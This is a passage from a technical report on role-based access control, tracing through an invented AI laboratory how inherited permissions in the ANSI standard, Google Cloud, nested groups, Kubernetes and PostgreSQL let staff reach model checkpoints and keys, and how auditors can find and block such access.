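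The CTO role is the kind of broad role that the proposers feared. Under permission inheritance, a CTO who activates only that role gets both raw read and key release, so single-role sessions would not help. Li and colleagues answer that an overpowerful role is at least obvious, but it is less obvious in a hierarchy, where the CTO role has no direct permission on weights or keys. Their claim about least privilege holds only if the roles are narrow. Still, they asked only for the standard to recognise products with single-role sessions, as it already recognises limited hierarchies, and the reply gives no convincing reason to refuse.

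Li and colleagues asked ANSI to specify which of the three meanings of inheritance a product should use. They suggested user and permission inheritance in every system, plus activation inheritance wherever people can activate several roles together. The proposers objected that the analysis was incomplete because it separated user and permission inheritance in only one of several possible ways, whereas the standard integrates them. They thought practitioners would be confused if hierarchies meant different things in different circumstances. They also said it was incorrect that a user cannot activate the junior role directly under activation inheritance alone. They wrote that the standard permits direct activation, which made the rest of the discussion moot. In their experience, the main difficulty was constructing roles and hierarchies.

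The objection to the critics' statement fails because Li and colleagues were describing a hypothetical system with only activation inheritance, as the word "alone" shows. The standard also includes user inheritance, which is why Carla can activate Training Engineer directly.

The worry about confusion is reasonable but limited. Every product that conforms to the standard must let people activate several roles at once, so hierarchies would mean the same thing in all of them if the critics' advice were followed. The meaning would vary only if ANSI also admitted products that allow only one role per session or have no sessions.

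The analysis was indeed incomplete, and Sandhu himself had published another way to separate the meanings nine years earlier. But listing more alternatives would not remove the security gap that Li and colleagues had found, which the reply does not discuss.

### The gap in dynamic separation of duty

Dynamic separation of duty is a rule against having certain roles active together. ANSI gives the example of an employee who is both a Cashier and a Cashier Supervisor. Supervisors acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open drawer, so the employee has to drop the Cashier role, which closes the drawer, before acting as Supervisor. The laboratory might apply the same kind of rule to Storage Operator and Key Custodian, which together allow someone to read and unlock an encrypted checkpoint:

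|active(s) ∩ {Storage Operator, Key Custodian}| < 2

If the CTO activates only the CTO role, neither of the two roles in the rule is active, so the count is zero and the system allows the session. If permissions are inherited in sessions, the CTO still has both raw read and key release, even though the rule would stop an employee who belonged directly to the two junior roles from activating both.

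Li and colleagues describe a version with two senior roles, each above one of the conflicting roles. In the laboratory, someone who belonged to both the Infrastructure Manager and Security Manager roles could activate both and get the same result.

Whether a product has this gap depends on how it checks access. Under Liu and Stoller's literal reading, the CTO would have to activate Storage Operator and Key Custodian by name, and the system would refuse to activate the second. An administrator can test for the gap by creating three harmless roles, with one senior to the other two and a rule that the two junior roles can't be active together. The administrator then activates the senior role and tries both junior roles' permissions.

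The critics propose activation inheritance, under which activating the CTO role would also activate every role below it, so the rule would block the session. This closes the gap, but Kuhn had already identified a problem with it in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. If activating a role also activates its juniors, two mutually exclusive roles cannot have a common senior. Kuhn notes that a "root" role above all the others could never be activated. The laboratory's CTO could not activate the CTO role or use the email access it inherits from Staff.

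### Separate hierarchies for using and activating

Sandhu's *Role Activation Hierarchies* (1998) resolves this with two hierarchies. A usage hierarchy determines which permissions a role inherits, and an activation hierarchy determines which other roles its members may activate.

Sandhu's example is a shop with a Cashier role and a Manager role. Managers can correct errors that cashiers cannot, and a manager may also work as a cashier, but nobody may do both at once. Manager should be above Cashier for activation, so that an administrator does not have to enrol every manager as a cashier, but not for usage, because a manager would then have both roles' permissions at once. A single hierarchy cannot meet both aims.

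Formally, let ⪰ now stand for the usage hierarchy and ⊒ for the activation hierarchy. The activation hierarchy contains every relationship in the usage hierarchy and may contain more:

r1 ⪰ r2 ⇒ r1 ⊒ r2

roles that u may activate = { r : (u, r′) ∈ UA for some r′ ⊒ r }

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ with r ⪰ r′, where r is active in s }

The laboratory could make the CTO role's links to Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager and Security Manager count only for activation. It would also need an ordinary link from the CTO role to Staff, or the CTO would lose email. The CTO would then log in without access to weights or keys, and could activate Infrastructure Manager when a storage problem required it.

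The original rule would still have a hole, since the CTO could activate Infrastructure Manager and Security Manager together. Sandhu forbids conflicting roles to have a common senior in the usage hierarchy, but that condition does not cover two different seniors in one session. The rule should count the conflicting roles whose permissions the session has, whether or not anyone activated them by name:

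|{ q ∈ {Storage Operator, Key Custodian} : r ⪰ q for some r active in s }| < 2

The system would now refuse that combination but still let the CTO activate either manager role separately. Training Engineer also has the raw read permission, so the laboratory needs a similar rule for Training Engineer and Key Custodian.

The CTO could also use two sessions, reading the encrypted files in one and releasing the key in the other. ANSI's text describes dynamic separation of duty as limiting roles "within or across" a user's sessions, but the formula counts only the roles in one session. Even counting roles across all open sessions would not stop someone who copied the files on Monday, logged out, and released the key on Tuesday.

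In *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, Chadwick, Xu and colleagues propose rules that take past sessions into account. In one example, a bank promotes a teller to auditor before the annual audit. The employee could then audit their own transactions, although they never held both roles at once. The system would keep a history of what each person has done within a defined business context, such as an audit period, and refuse them a conflicting role or privilege later in that context.

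The laboratory could treat a single checkpoint as the context, so that anyone who has read its encrypted files may not release its key, and vice versa. The version that names privileges suits this better than the one that names roles, because a role rule could miss a permission inherited through a senior role. The system would have to keep the history for as long as a stolen copy was worth unlocking, which could be much longer than an audit period.

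### How far activation protects weights

Suppose Carla's product lets her activate Evaluator without Research Lead or Training Engineer, and she does so. If she accidentally tells a script to copy the checkpoint folder to a shared drive, the copy fails because her session does not have raw read. Her session is also as well protected against malicious scripts as Ben's is with only Evaluator active. Sandhu remarks that role-based access control developed mainly from questions about users' authority, while older models based on security labels were much more concerned with Trojan horses, harmful programs that run with a user's permissions. Activating fewer roles gives role-based systems some protection against Trojan horses.

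How much protection an inactive role provides depends on what it takes to activate it. ANSI's function AddActiveRole checks that the session belongs to the user, that the user is authorized for the role, that the role is not already active and that any dynamic separation rules allow it. It does not require a fresh password, a reason or a colleague's approval. A program that controls Carla's session might therefore be able to activate Training Engineer by calling the same function. The laboratory can make this harder by requiring something the program does not have, such as a touch on a hardware key or approval from a second person. It could also set a time limit on activation.

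Which roles are active by default also matters. If every session starts with Research Lead active and permissions are inherited, Carla has to remember to switch that role off before she tests a model. Starting with only Evaluator active keeps her from accidentally testing with Research Lead's permissions.

None of this restrains Carla, or a thief who has everything she uses to log in. She is authorized for Training Engineer whichever roles she activates, so she remains one of the 28 people with raw read. Activation limits the damage from accidents and some hijacked sessions. To reduce the number of people who could deliberately take the weights, the laboratory has to change the role assignments, the permissions or the links between roles.

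Explicit activation does give the laboratory evidence for that decision. The ANSI standard includes an optional function that lists the active roles in a session, and a product that logged this list would show each time a lead activated Training Engineer. With permission inheritance, the log might show only Research Lead, whether or not Carla had opened a checkpoint. If the eight leads went a year without activating Training Engineer, it would be hard to argue that they needed raw read.

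## How inherited access builds up and how it is found

Carla's raw read access came from a link between two roles. Inherited access like this is usually a side effect of a change an administrator made for another reason, such as giving a junior role one more permission, connecting two parts of the hierarchy, promoting somebody, or giving a team some access for a month. The administrator sees the role or person they are editing, but much of the effect is on roles higher in the hierarchy.

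### New permissions and new links

ANSI's command for attaching a permission to a role, GrantPermission, checks only that the permission and the role exist. It doesn't warn the administrator about who else will receive the permission through the hierarchy.

Say an engineer on night duty at the laboratory cannot restart a server because its disks are encrypted and every Key Custodian is asleep. The next morning the administrator adds the key release permission to the Infrastructure Engineer role. The permission reaches 38 people. Thirty are the engineers in that role, who cannot read the weight files, so the change looks fairly safe. The other eight are the Storage Operators, the Infrastructure Managers and the CTO, who inherit the permission and all have raw read. The number of people who can both read an encrypted checkpoint and unlock it rises from one to eight.

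A new link can spread access further, because it puts everything above one role over everything below another. AddInheritance enlarges the hierarchy as follows:

⪰′ = ⪰ ∪ { (r, q) : r ⪰ new senior role and new junior role ⪰ q }

Suppose the evaluators need to rearrange very large test sets on the laboratory's disks, so the administrator puts Evaluator above Storage Operator for a month. Three roles are at or above Evaluator (Evaluator, Research Lead and CTO), and three are at or below Storage Operator (Storage Operator, Infrastructure Engineer and Staff), so the formula gives nine pairs. Five of them were already in the hierarchy. The other four put Evaluator and Research Lead above both Storage Operator and Infrastructure Engineer, although the administrator asked only for Evaluator to be above Storage Operator.

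### People who change jobs

*Privilege creep* is the usual name in cyber security for access that accumulates over a person's career. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk from both people and AI systems, notes that it can happen because nobody cancels old access rights when an employee changes roles. The paper adds that some insiders deliberately obtain access well beyond what their jobs require.

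The standard's commands make it easy to leave an old role in place by accident when someone is promoted. AssignUser adds a person to a role without removing their other roles. Removing the old role requires a separate command, DeassignUser, and the promotion works even if nobody runs it.

Keeping an old role may not change a person's access for years. Imagine that Dan, another of the eight Research Leads, used to be a Training Engineer and still belongs to that role. He has raw read either way, because Research Lead inherits it. If the laboratory later decides that leads should not open weight files and cuts the link, the other seven leads lose raw read, but Dan keeps it through his old role. The effect is more immediate when someone moves between branches. A Storage Operator who becomes a Security Manager without giving up the old role can both read checkpoints and release their keys.

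Carla inherits the Training Engineer role through Research Lead and was never assigned it directly. The formal DeassignUser command works only on direct assignments, so an administrator who wants to take the role away from her must either remove her from Research Lead or cut the link between the two roles for all eight leads. An annex to the standard lets implementers decide whether an administrator may also remove someone from an inherited role. A product that allows this has to store an exception for Carla, and a reviewer has to know that such exceptions exist.

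Jamison (2026) reports in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* that, in a recent audit of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), 17 percent of employees who transferred within the agency had kept access they no longer needed. CBP also failed to promptly disable 20 percent of the sampled accounts of employees who had left. According to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, the agency blamed human error and an inability to track changes in access accurately over time, among other things. The 17 percent covers all kinds of access at a large government agency, so it is only a rough guide to what an AI developer might find. Still, if about one in six people who transfer keep access they no longer need, a laboratory that often reorganises its teams should expect to find a few people like Dan.

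### What a temporary link leaves behind

The evaluators finish with their test sets and the administrator deletes the link. Besides raw read, Storage Operator carries storage administration. What happens to that permission depends on how the product handles deletion:

| Stage | People with storage administration | People with raw read |
|---|---|---|
| Before the temporary link | 8 | 28 |
| While the link exists | 31 | 43 |
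| After deletion, if the product preserves implied links | 16 | 28 |
| After deletion, if the product breaks implied links | 8 | 28 |

The temporary link gives storage administration to 15 Evaluators and the eight Research Leads above them. If the product preserves implied links, deleting the temporary link removes only the relationship between Evaluator and Storage Operator. The Evaluators lose storage administration, but all eight leads keep it, even though they had it only through the Evaluators. The Evaluators also keep the permissions of Infrastructure Engineers.

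A reviewer who checked only raw read would miss all of this. The raw-read count goes from 28 to 43 and back to 28, because the leads already had raw read through Training Engineer. The leads can now also delete backups and change storage settings. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) discusses the same weakness in automated policy checks, which can cover only the goals that somebody wrote down in advance and so miss excess permissions outside those goals. It cites a system called OPMonitor, which looks for such permissions by comparing permissions with a baseline inferred from usage logs.

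Breaking implied links works correctly here, although it cut people off from their email when the temporary link ran from Security Analyst. Evaluator's only original link is to Researcher. The route through Storage Operator does not pass through Researcher, so the original link stays direct and is not broken.

The standard's formal command breaks implied links, as Li and colleagues write, although *RBAC Standard Rationale* describes the standard as retaining them. The definition of DeleteInheritance in section 6.2.1.1 of the 2004 text, where ≻≻ relates a role to one directly below it, is

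⪰′ = (≻≻ \ {(senior role, junior role)})*

The backslash removes the deleted link from the set of direct links. The star then rebuilds the hierarchy from the remaining links, adding whatever follows from them by reflexivity and transitivity. Research Lead was above Storage Operator only through Evaluator, so the rebuilt hierarchy no longer includes that relationship, and research leads lose storage administration.

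However, the annex that permits either behaviour is a binding part of the standard, so a product that preserves implied links also conforms. A buyer therefore has to test the product by putting a harmless role A above B, adding a temporary link from B down to C, deleting that link, and checking whether members of A can still use C's permission.

Li and colleagues found another problem with the formal command, which can delete only direct links. If Research Lead had already been linked to Storage Operator when the Evaluators got their link, the leads' link would have stopped counting as direct, because Evaluator now lay between the two roles. An administrator could not have deleted the leads' link to revoke their access during that month. Deleting the Evaluators' link at the end of the month would then have removed both links.

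Their proposal to record the links that administrators create would avoid this problem too. A product could still store a copy of the full hierarchy for speed, as long as it distinguishes created links from implied ones. The proposers, who preferred delegation for temporary needs, noted in their reply that many different sets of links can produce the same partial order. This is also the critics' main argument, because it means the hierarchy alone doesn't show which links an administrator intended, and any choice the product makes after a deletion is a guess.

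### What the review functions return

ANSI's standard includes functions for reviewing access, but the ones that an auditor of checkpoints most needs are optional.

| Function | What it returns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AssignedUsers, AssignedRoles | The people directly in a role, or a person's direct roles | Required in every conforming product |
| AuthorizedUsers, AuthorizedRoles | The same, including inherited membership | Standard in products with hierarchies |
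| RolePermissions, UserPermissions | Everything a role or person can do, including inherited permissions | Optional |
| RoleOperationsOnObject, UserOperationsOnObject | What a role or person can do to one object, such as a checkpoint | Optional |

The drafters describe the review of roles' permissions as highly desirable. They left it optional because many well-accepted products did not offer it.

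Without the optional functions, an auditor can list everyone authorized for a role but cannot look up which roles can read a checkpoint. The obvious role to try is Training Engineer, for which AuthorizedUsers returns 21 people. The real total is 28, because four Storage Operators and three Infrastructure Managers can read the same files by another route. An auditor who doesn't already know that Storage Operator has raw read access can't find this out with the required functions, and would have to read the storage system's access lists and match the groups there to roles.

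The optional functions would give the right total, but slowly. None of them lists the people who can open a given checkpoint, so the auditor would have to run UserOperationsOnObject for each of the 148 employees and repeat this for every checkpoint. The result for the CTO would include "read" but would not show that the CTO inherits this permission through two separate branches, so someone who wanted to revoke it would not know which links in the hierarchy to remove.

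Organisations also have to run the functions that reveal inherited access, and some don't. *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the US Transportation Security Administration did not review account access annually. Government auditors attributed the agency's weaknesses to staff shortages, limited resources and time, and inadequate policies. The agency has since introduced monthly reviews.

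### Searching for everyone who can reach a checkpoint

If an administrator can export the role assignments, the permission assignments and the links between roles, a short search finds everyone who can read a checkpoint and how each of them got the permission. It starts at the checkpoint and works upwards:

1. List the roles that carry raw read on the checkpoint directly, and start a path at each one.
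2. Take an unfinished path and look at its highest role. Record everyone assigned directly to that role, together with the path.
3. Find the roles directly above that role. For each one, copy the path, add the new role to the end and put the copy among the unfinished paths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unfinished paths remain.

The search always ends, because a hierarchy has no loops. In the original laboratory, before any of these changes, it produces six paths:

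| Path from the permission upwards | People |
|---|---|
| Training Engineer | 12 |
| Training Engineer → Research Lead | 8 |
| Training Engineer → Research Lead → CTO | 1 |
| Storage Operator | 4 |
| Storage Operator → Infrastructure Manager | 3 |
| Storage Operator → Infrastructure Manager → CTO | 1 |

The table has 29 entries for 28 people because the CTO appears twice. While the Evaluators' temporary link exists, the search finds three more paths, and every Research Lead appears a second time. An administrator could therefore see in advance that cutting the leads' link to Training Engineer would not remove their raw read. Dan would have an extra entry as a direct member of Training Engineer.

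The paths can also show relationships that remain after a link is deleted. If the product preserved the implied relationships, a search for storage administration would show Research Lead directly above Storage Operator, with no Evaluator in between. If the product also logs administrators' commands, the reviewer will find that nobody created that link.

Listing every path can take too long in a large company. Each time a permission can pass through either of two roles on its way up, the number of paths doubles, so ten such choices in a row give 1,024 paths. A faster search visits each role only once and keeps the first path it finds. It still finds every person, but it would show only one path for the CTO. A reviewer can use the faster search to get the list of names, then trace all the paths for people whose access looks wrong.

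After searching for raw read access, the reviewer should repeat the search for storage administration, key release and permission to run unrestricted jobs that load the weights. Anyone on both the raw read and key release lists can steal a checkpoint and unlock it without help. In the original laboratory, that person is the CTO.

The search also needs to cover people who could give themselves access. In the CBP audit, more than 76,000 network users could change passwords and permissions through a highly privileged service account, a type of account meant for software. Jamison adds that auditors found over 100 ways for users to gain administrator-level access without authorisation. A search of role links alone would have missed these. According to FedScoop, the auditors used technical assessments and penetration testing (attempts to break in) as well as documents and interviews. For weights,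 the reviewer can link anyone who can edit a role's membership or reset its members' passwords to that role, then run the same search.

### How much excess access organisations have

Access-control policies and logs are rarely public, as *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* notes, so the evidence on excess permissions is patchy. None of the figures below comes from an AI developer, and none separates inherited permissions from directly granted ones.

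One of the more detailed audits covers iFAMS, a finance and purchasing system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that holds suppliers' prices and labour rates. The department's inspector general (VA OIG, 2026) sampled 20 users at one purchasing centre and found that all 20 had broader access than the rules allowed. It also found that, of the 2,818 people who could see the centre's data as of February 2025, 91 percent did not work there, and 78 percent of these users had roles with exceptionally broad access. Some people outside the centre may have had good reasons to see its data, so the 91 percent figure does not measure unnecessary access. The result for the 20 sampled users is stronger evidence, though the sample is small.

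The cause the auditors identified also applies to AI developers. The access controls in iFAMS were so coarse that supervisors had difficulty giving people only the access they needed. If a laboratory has one permission for reading all checkpoints, even a careful manager cannot give an engineer access to only one model.

After another 2026 audit, of a system that lets users access veterans' medical records, VA OIG recommended checking that users still needed their access and that administrators had configured the roles correctly. The checks differ because a person can belong to the right role even when that role grants too much access. In a role hierarchy, a reviewer should also check that each link between roles is still needed.

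Software permissions are easier to measure. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. A tool called PrivLess analyzed how each application's functions interacted to infer which permissions the application needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, about 284 times the 1,896 that the tool identified as necessary. Only 47.7 percent of the applications had any excess permissions.

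Much of that total comes from wildcards, which are patterns that grant every matching operation at once. The tool could have removed 98.69 percent of the permissions in applications that used wildcards, compared with 61.78 percent in those that did not. The share was lower still, at 41.35 percent, in applications whose developers set permissions separately for each function. The study covers programs rather than staff, so its figures are little evidence of how much access a research director has. But an administrator can also write a wildcard into a junior role, and every role above it will inherit the permissions it grants.

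Accounts can also multiply faster than reviewers can check them. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) tracked non-human identities, which are the accounts that programs use, in a company's production environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It used around 100 snapshots taken over about a year. About 11,000 of these accounts held permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared or became active again during the year. A single review at the start would have covered roughly a third of the accounts the study observed. Human accounts probably change more slowly, but training jobs and automated tools at an AI developer also need accounts, and some of those can load weights.

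Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) states that workers used only 4 percent of their permissions over 90 days. Oso analysed 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions in working applications, or about 1,500 permissions per person. The sample is very large, but Oso sells permission-management software and benefits if the problem looks severe. Ninety days is also a short period for some jobs. A Storage Operator might restore a checkpoint from backup only once a year, after a disk failure, but would still need permission to do it.

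## Inheritance in cloud storage, clusters and staff directories

The invented laboratory's hierarchy has so far consisted only of roles. A real laboratory also has storage for its checkpoints, clusters that load them, and a staff directory that records who belongs to which team. Each of these can pass on access, sometimes through features that are not usually considered role hierarchies. An administrator who removes every unwanted link between roles may therefore still leave a research director able to download checkpoints.

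### Google Cloud's resource tree

Google Cloud arranges everything a customer owns in a tree. The organisation is at the top. Below it are folders, which contain projects or other folders, and projects contain resources such as buckets, where the stored files are. An administrator gives people access through allow policies, which are lists of who has which role, and can attach one at any level of the tree. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, each resource inherits the policies above it, so its effective policy is a union:

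effective_policy(x) = ⋃ { policy(y) : y is x, or y contains x }

A bucket's own policy can give more people access, but it cannot remove access granted by the policy of a folder that contains it. A grant on a folder also applies to buckets created there later.

A grant in a resource tree passes downward from a container to its contents, whereas permissions in a role hierarchy pass upward. Granting a role higher in the tree leaves its permissions the same but applies them in more places. If Carla could read files in one bucket and an administrator moved her grant up to the folder, she could read files in every bucket in that folder, but a list of her roles would look the same as before.

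Google Cloud also has some inheritance between roles. Its documentation calls the older basic roles "concentric", meaning that Owner includes the permissions of Editor, which includes those of Viewer. Google Cloud automatically updates the permissions in its predefined roles, for example when it adds features, but a custom role based on a predefined role is a copy and does not receive those updates.

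The same documentation recommends that the resource tree match the company's structure. This helps keep departments' work separate, but it also gives each department a folder, and the easiest way to give a department head an overview is to grant them a role on that folder.

### A research director and a checkpoint bucket

Suppose the laboratory keeps its checkpoints in a bucket in a project called Training. Training is in a folder called Research, along with two other projects, Evaluation and Papers. Elena joins as research director and asks to see the test reports, which are in buckets in Evaluation and Papers. Google Cloud advises setting a role at folder level when somebody needs it across several projects, so the administrator grants Elena the Storage Object Viewer role on Research. Her access to the checkpoints follows in four steps:

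1. The folder's allow policy gives Elena the Storage Object Viewer role.
2. All three projects inherit the policy, including Training.
3. The checkpoint bucket inherits it from Training, although the bucket's own policy does not mention her.
4. The role includes storage.objects.list, which lets her see the names of the files, and storage.objects.get, which lets her download them.

Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for Cloud Storage* defines storage.objects.get as permission to read an object's data and metadata, so Elena can read the raw files. If the laboratory encrypts checkpoints before uploading them, she still needs a key to decrypt them. If it relies on the storage service's own encryption, the service decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them.

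The outcome depends on which role the administrator picks, and the names are a poor guide. Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* lists the permissions in each:

| Role | Does it include storage.objects.get? | What else matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Storage Object Viewer | Yes | Lists the files in a bucket |
| Storage Admin | Yes | Deletes files and changes who has access to the bucket |
| Storage Legacy Bucket Reader | No | Lists the files in a bucket |
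| roles/storage.viewer, described as a "viewer role for storage" | No | Lists buckets, but not the files in them |
| Viewer, the older basic role | Not by itself | Often gains it through a bucket's default settings |

The basic Viewer role is the most confusing of these, because its name doesn't show whether a person who holds it can copy a checkpoint. The role has no built-in permission to open stored files. But when somebody creates a bucket with uniform bucket-level access, a setting that turns off separate access lists for individual files, Google Cloud gives the project's Viewers two more roles on that bucket, one of which includes storage.objects.get, the permission to open files. An administrator can remove this default. On buckets without the setting, Viewers can list the files, and the access list on each new file often lets them open it too.

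With the Storage Admin role on the folder, Elena could also delete checkpoints and edit the bucket's allow policy. If she added a colleague to that policy, the colleague would keep access after the administrator withdrew Elena's role.

### Finding and blocking Elena's access

Google Cloud's audit tool, Policy Analyzer, can do much of the search up the resource tree that a reviewer would otherwise do by hand. According to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*, the reviewer names a bucket and a permission, and the tool lists the policy entries that grant that permission and where each entry sits in the tree.

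The auditor also has to choose a scope. A search of the Training project examines only the policies on Training and its contents, so it misses Elena. A search of the whole organisation finds her and shows that her grant is on Research. An engineer who runs only Training may be unable to check this, because seeing a folder's policy requires permission on that folder. The person responsible for the checkpoints might therefore have no way to learn that Elena can read them.

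The tool also does not examine access lists on individual files, and an ordinary query does not show who can impersonate a service account. Anyone who can impersonate a training job's account can read whatever the job reads. Policy Analyzer can search for these people too, but only through the command line or the programming interface.

The simplest repair is to remove the grant on Research and give Elena the role only on Evaluation and Papers. The laboratory can also use a deny policy, which Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes as a guardrail. A deny rule lists people or groups, the permissions they may not use, and any exceptions. Google Cloud checks deny rules before allow policies, so deny rules override every role. Resources lower in the tree inherit them, and a more permissive policy there cannot undo them.

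For the checkpoints, a rule on Training could deny storage.objects.get to everyone except the Training Engineers, Storage Operators and service accounts that need it. This is safer than a rule that names Elena, because it also covers the next director. Deny policies attach to organisations, folders and projects rather than to buckets, so the checkpoints should preferably have their own project. Google Cloud also supports denial for only some permissions, so the administrator has to confirm that storage.objects.get is one of them before relying on the rule.

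Policy Analyzer ignores deny rules and would still report that Elena has raw read. Google Cloud's Policy Troubleshooter, which checks whether a particular account can use a particular resource, accounts for them. A reviewer can get the list of names from Policy Analyzer and test the doubtful ones with Policy Troubleshooter. Policy Troubleshooter also accounts for principal access boundary policies, which limit the resources an account can reach. Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* includes permissions in Google Cloud's key management service, so the laboratory could use such a policy to help keep research staff away from the keys.

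### Groups inside groups

Google Cloud advises administrators to grant roles to groups where possible, since changing a group's members is easier than editing a policy. Groups can also contain other groups, a practice Google (2020) describes as common because it can reduce duplication and simplify administration.

Suppose the laboratory has a group called checkpoint-project, which has raw read on the bucket and contains the 12 Training Engineers. Somebody adds the managers' group to checkpoint-project so that the company's managers receive the project's announcements. The managers' group contains the CTO, the eight Research Leads, the three Infrastructure Managers and the two Security Managers. All 14 can now read checkpoints, so checkpoint-project gives raw read to 26 people, although its list of direct members has grown by only one entry.

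Members of the inner group receive the outer group's access. The managers' group is inside the project group, so its members have the project's access as well as their own, which makes it the senior role in a role hierarchy. It is easy to nest the groups the wrong way round. If the project group were inside the managers' group, the engineers would get the managers' access, perhaps including salary records, and the managers would gain nothing.

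Many companies already have groups that follow rank. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Google groups* describes organisational groups, which typically come from human resources data and may reflect departments or reporting lines. If the managers' group is one of these, a promotion in the personnel system gives the new manager raw read access to the weights without requiring approval from anyone who looks after them.

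An administrator can stop this by removing the managers' group from checkpoint-project or by writing a deny rule against the managers' group, since deny rules can apply to groups as well as individuals. Whoever owns checkpoint-project can add the managers back, so the laboratory also has to control who owns it.

In 2020, Google announced tools that show a group's indirect members and the chain of groups through which they belong. Policy Analyzer can list up to 1,000 members per group, but it expands nested groups only if the auditor has permission to read them in the staff directory. An auditor without that permission may see the group name checkpoint-project instead of the names of its 26 members.

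### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces. A role binding gives people a role in one namespace, and a cluster role binding gives it to them in all namespaces, much like a grant at the top of a resource tree. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* includes an example of a cluster role binding for a group called "manager", whose members can read Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys, in every namespace. The example only shows the syntax, but a laboratory that copied it would let its managers read any storage passwords that its training programs keep in Secrets.

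Kubernetes also has a form of inheritance between roles, called aggregation. An administrator sets up an aggregated cluster role to collect the permissions of every cluster role with a certain label, and a background program keeps it up to date. The aggregated role is the senior role, and the labeled roles are its juniors. ANSI's AddInheritance command requires an administrator to name both roles to create a link, whereas in Kubernetes, labeling the junior role changes the senior role's permissions without anyone editing it.

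Suppose the eight Research Leads have an aggregated Monitoring role for following training runs. An administrator creates a small role to let a new dashboard read a password, and gives the role the Monitoring label because the dashboard is a monitoring tool. If the small role allows reading every Secret in the cluster, and the leads hold Monitoring across the cluster, all eight can read every Secret.

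Jia (2026), in *Simplifying permission management using Kubernetes ClusterRole aggregation in HPE Private Cloud AI*, recommends aggregation because manual role updates become more difficult and error-prone as clusters change. Manual updates do have that drawback, but they at least require someone to look at the senior role. As a partial safeguard, Kubernetes normally lets people create or change a role only if they already have all the permissions in it. This stops engineers from granting access they don't have, but it doesn't stop an administrator with wide access from passing some of it on by accident.

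Kubernetes' default "edit" and "admin" roles, which use aggregation, once let people change certain network routing records. After the vulnerability CVE-2021-25740 was discovered, the developers removed this permission from the roles in clusters created on version 1.22 or later. Older clusters keep it after an upgrade unless an administrator removes it.

Kubernetes' role system has no deny rules, so an administrator cannot block one inherited permission for one person. Editing the aggregated role by hand also fails, because the software overwrites the change. The administrator has to remove the label, change the junior role or remove the binding. None of these changes affects members of the system:masters group, who bypass the role system.

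For checkpoints, the permission to start programs is probably a bigger concern than aggregation. A training program often reads its checkpoints from a volume, which is storage that Kubernetes attaches to the program. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create workloads in a namespace implicitly gets access to the Secrets and volumes that programs there can mount, along with the permissions of every service account in the namespace. A Research Lead with the "edit" role in the training namespace could therefore start a program that mounts the checkpoint volume and copies the files, even though no administrator had explicitly given the lead permission to read checkpoints.

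The "view" role is much safer for a lead who only wants to follow a run, since it is read-only and excludes Secrets. For leads who need to run programs, the laboratory can provide a separate namespace without access to the checkpoint volume. The Kubernetes documentation advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

*Kubernetes RBAC Configuration Reference* lists the command "kubectl auth can-i" as the key tool for checking permissions. The command shows whether a given user can perform a given operation. An auditor needs to check both whether a lead can read Secrets and whether the lead can create Pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs.

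### PostgreSQL

A laboratory is unlikely to store weight files in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, but might use it to catalogue checkpoints and their locations. PostgreSQL's access rules are unusually clear about the difference between having a role's permissions and being able to activate the role, which the ANSI standard leaves vague.

In PostgreSQL, a role can represent a person or a group, and an administrator can make one role a member of another. PostgreSQL's documentation describes two settings for each membership. With INHERIT, the member automatically has the privileges of the other role. With SET, the member can temporarily become the other role by using the command SET ROLE. The laboratory could write:

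- GRANT research_lead TO carla WITH INHERIT TRUE
- GRANT training_engineer TO research_lead WITH INHERIT FALSE

When Carla logs in, she has the privileges of research_lead but not those of training_engineer, because inheritance stops at any membership without INHERIT. She can still run SET ROLE training_engineer, since SET is on by default. The administrator can prevent this by adding SET FALSE to the second line.

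Switching replaces the privileges of Carla's login role instead of adding to them. This makes combining roles harder than in a product that follows Sandhu's activation hierarchy, where several roles can be active together. If none of the CTO's memberships had INHERIT, the CTO could use only one role's privileges at a time but could still switch between roles.

INHERIT is on by default, so if somebody builds a hierarchy without thinking about the setting, it will pass everything upward. Before version 16, PostgreSQL also applied the setting to a role as a whole, so Carla would have inherited from all of her roles or none.

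The database's built-in function has_table_privilege checks whether a person can use a table immediately, including through inherited privileges. It does not count tables that the person could open only after switching roles, so an auditor needs another function, pg_has_role, to find out which roles the person can switch to.

### Access that crosses systems

The systems differ most in what an administrator can do about access that has already passed on:

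| System | What passes on, and in which direction | How to block it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud resource tree | A role grant, down to everything in the container | Deny rule, for supported permissions | Policy Analyzer, then Policy Troubleshooter |
| Nested Google groups | The outer group's access, to members of the inner group | Take out the inner group, or deny it the permission | Membership tools, or Policy Analyzer with groups expanded |
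| Kubernetes aggregation | A labelled role's permissions, up to the aggregated role | Remove the label; no deny rules | "kubectl auth can-i" |
| Kubernetes workloads | Data and credentials in a namespace, to anyone who can start programs there | Separate namespaces | "kubectl auth can-i", for creating Pods |
| PostgreSQL membership | A role's privileges, to its members | INHERIT FALSE, and SET FALSE to prevent switching | has_table_privilege and pg_has_role |

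Inherited access to the weights can depend on several of these systems at once. Suppose the personnel system adds Elena to the managers' group, which somebody has put inside another group called training-team. The cluster gives training-team the "edit" role in the training namespace, where programs can mount the checkpoint volume. Elena can then copy the weights even if the administrator has already removed her role on the Research folder.

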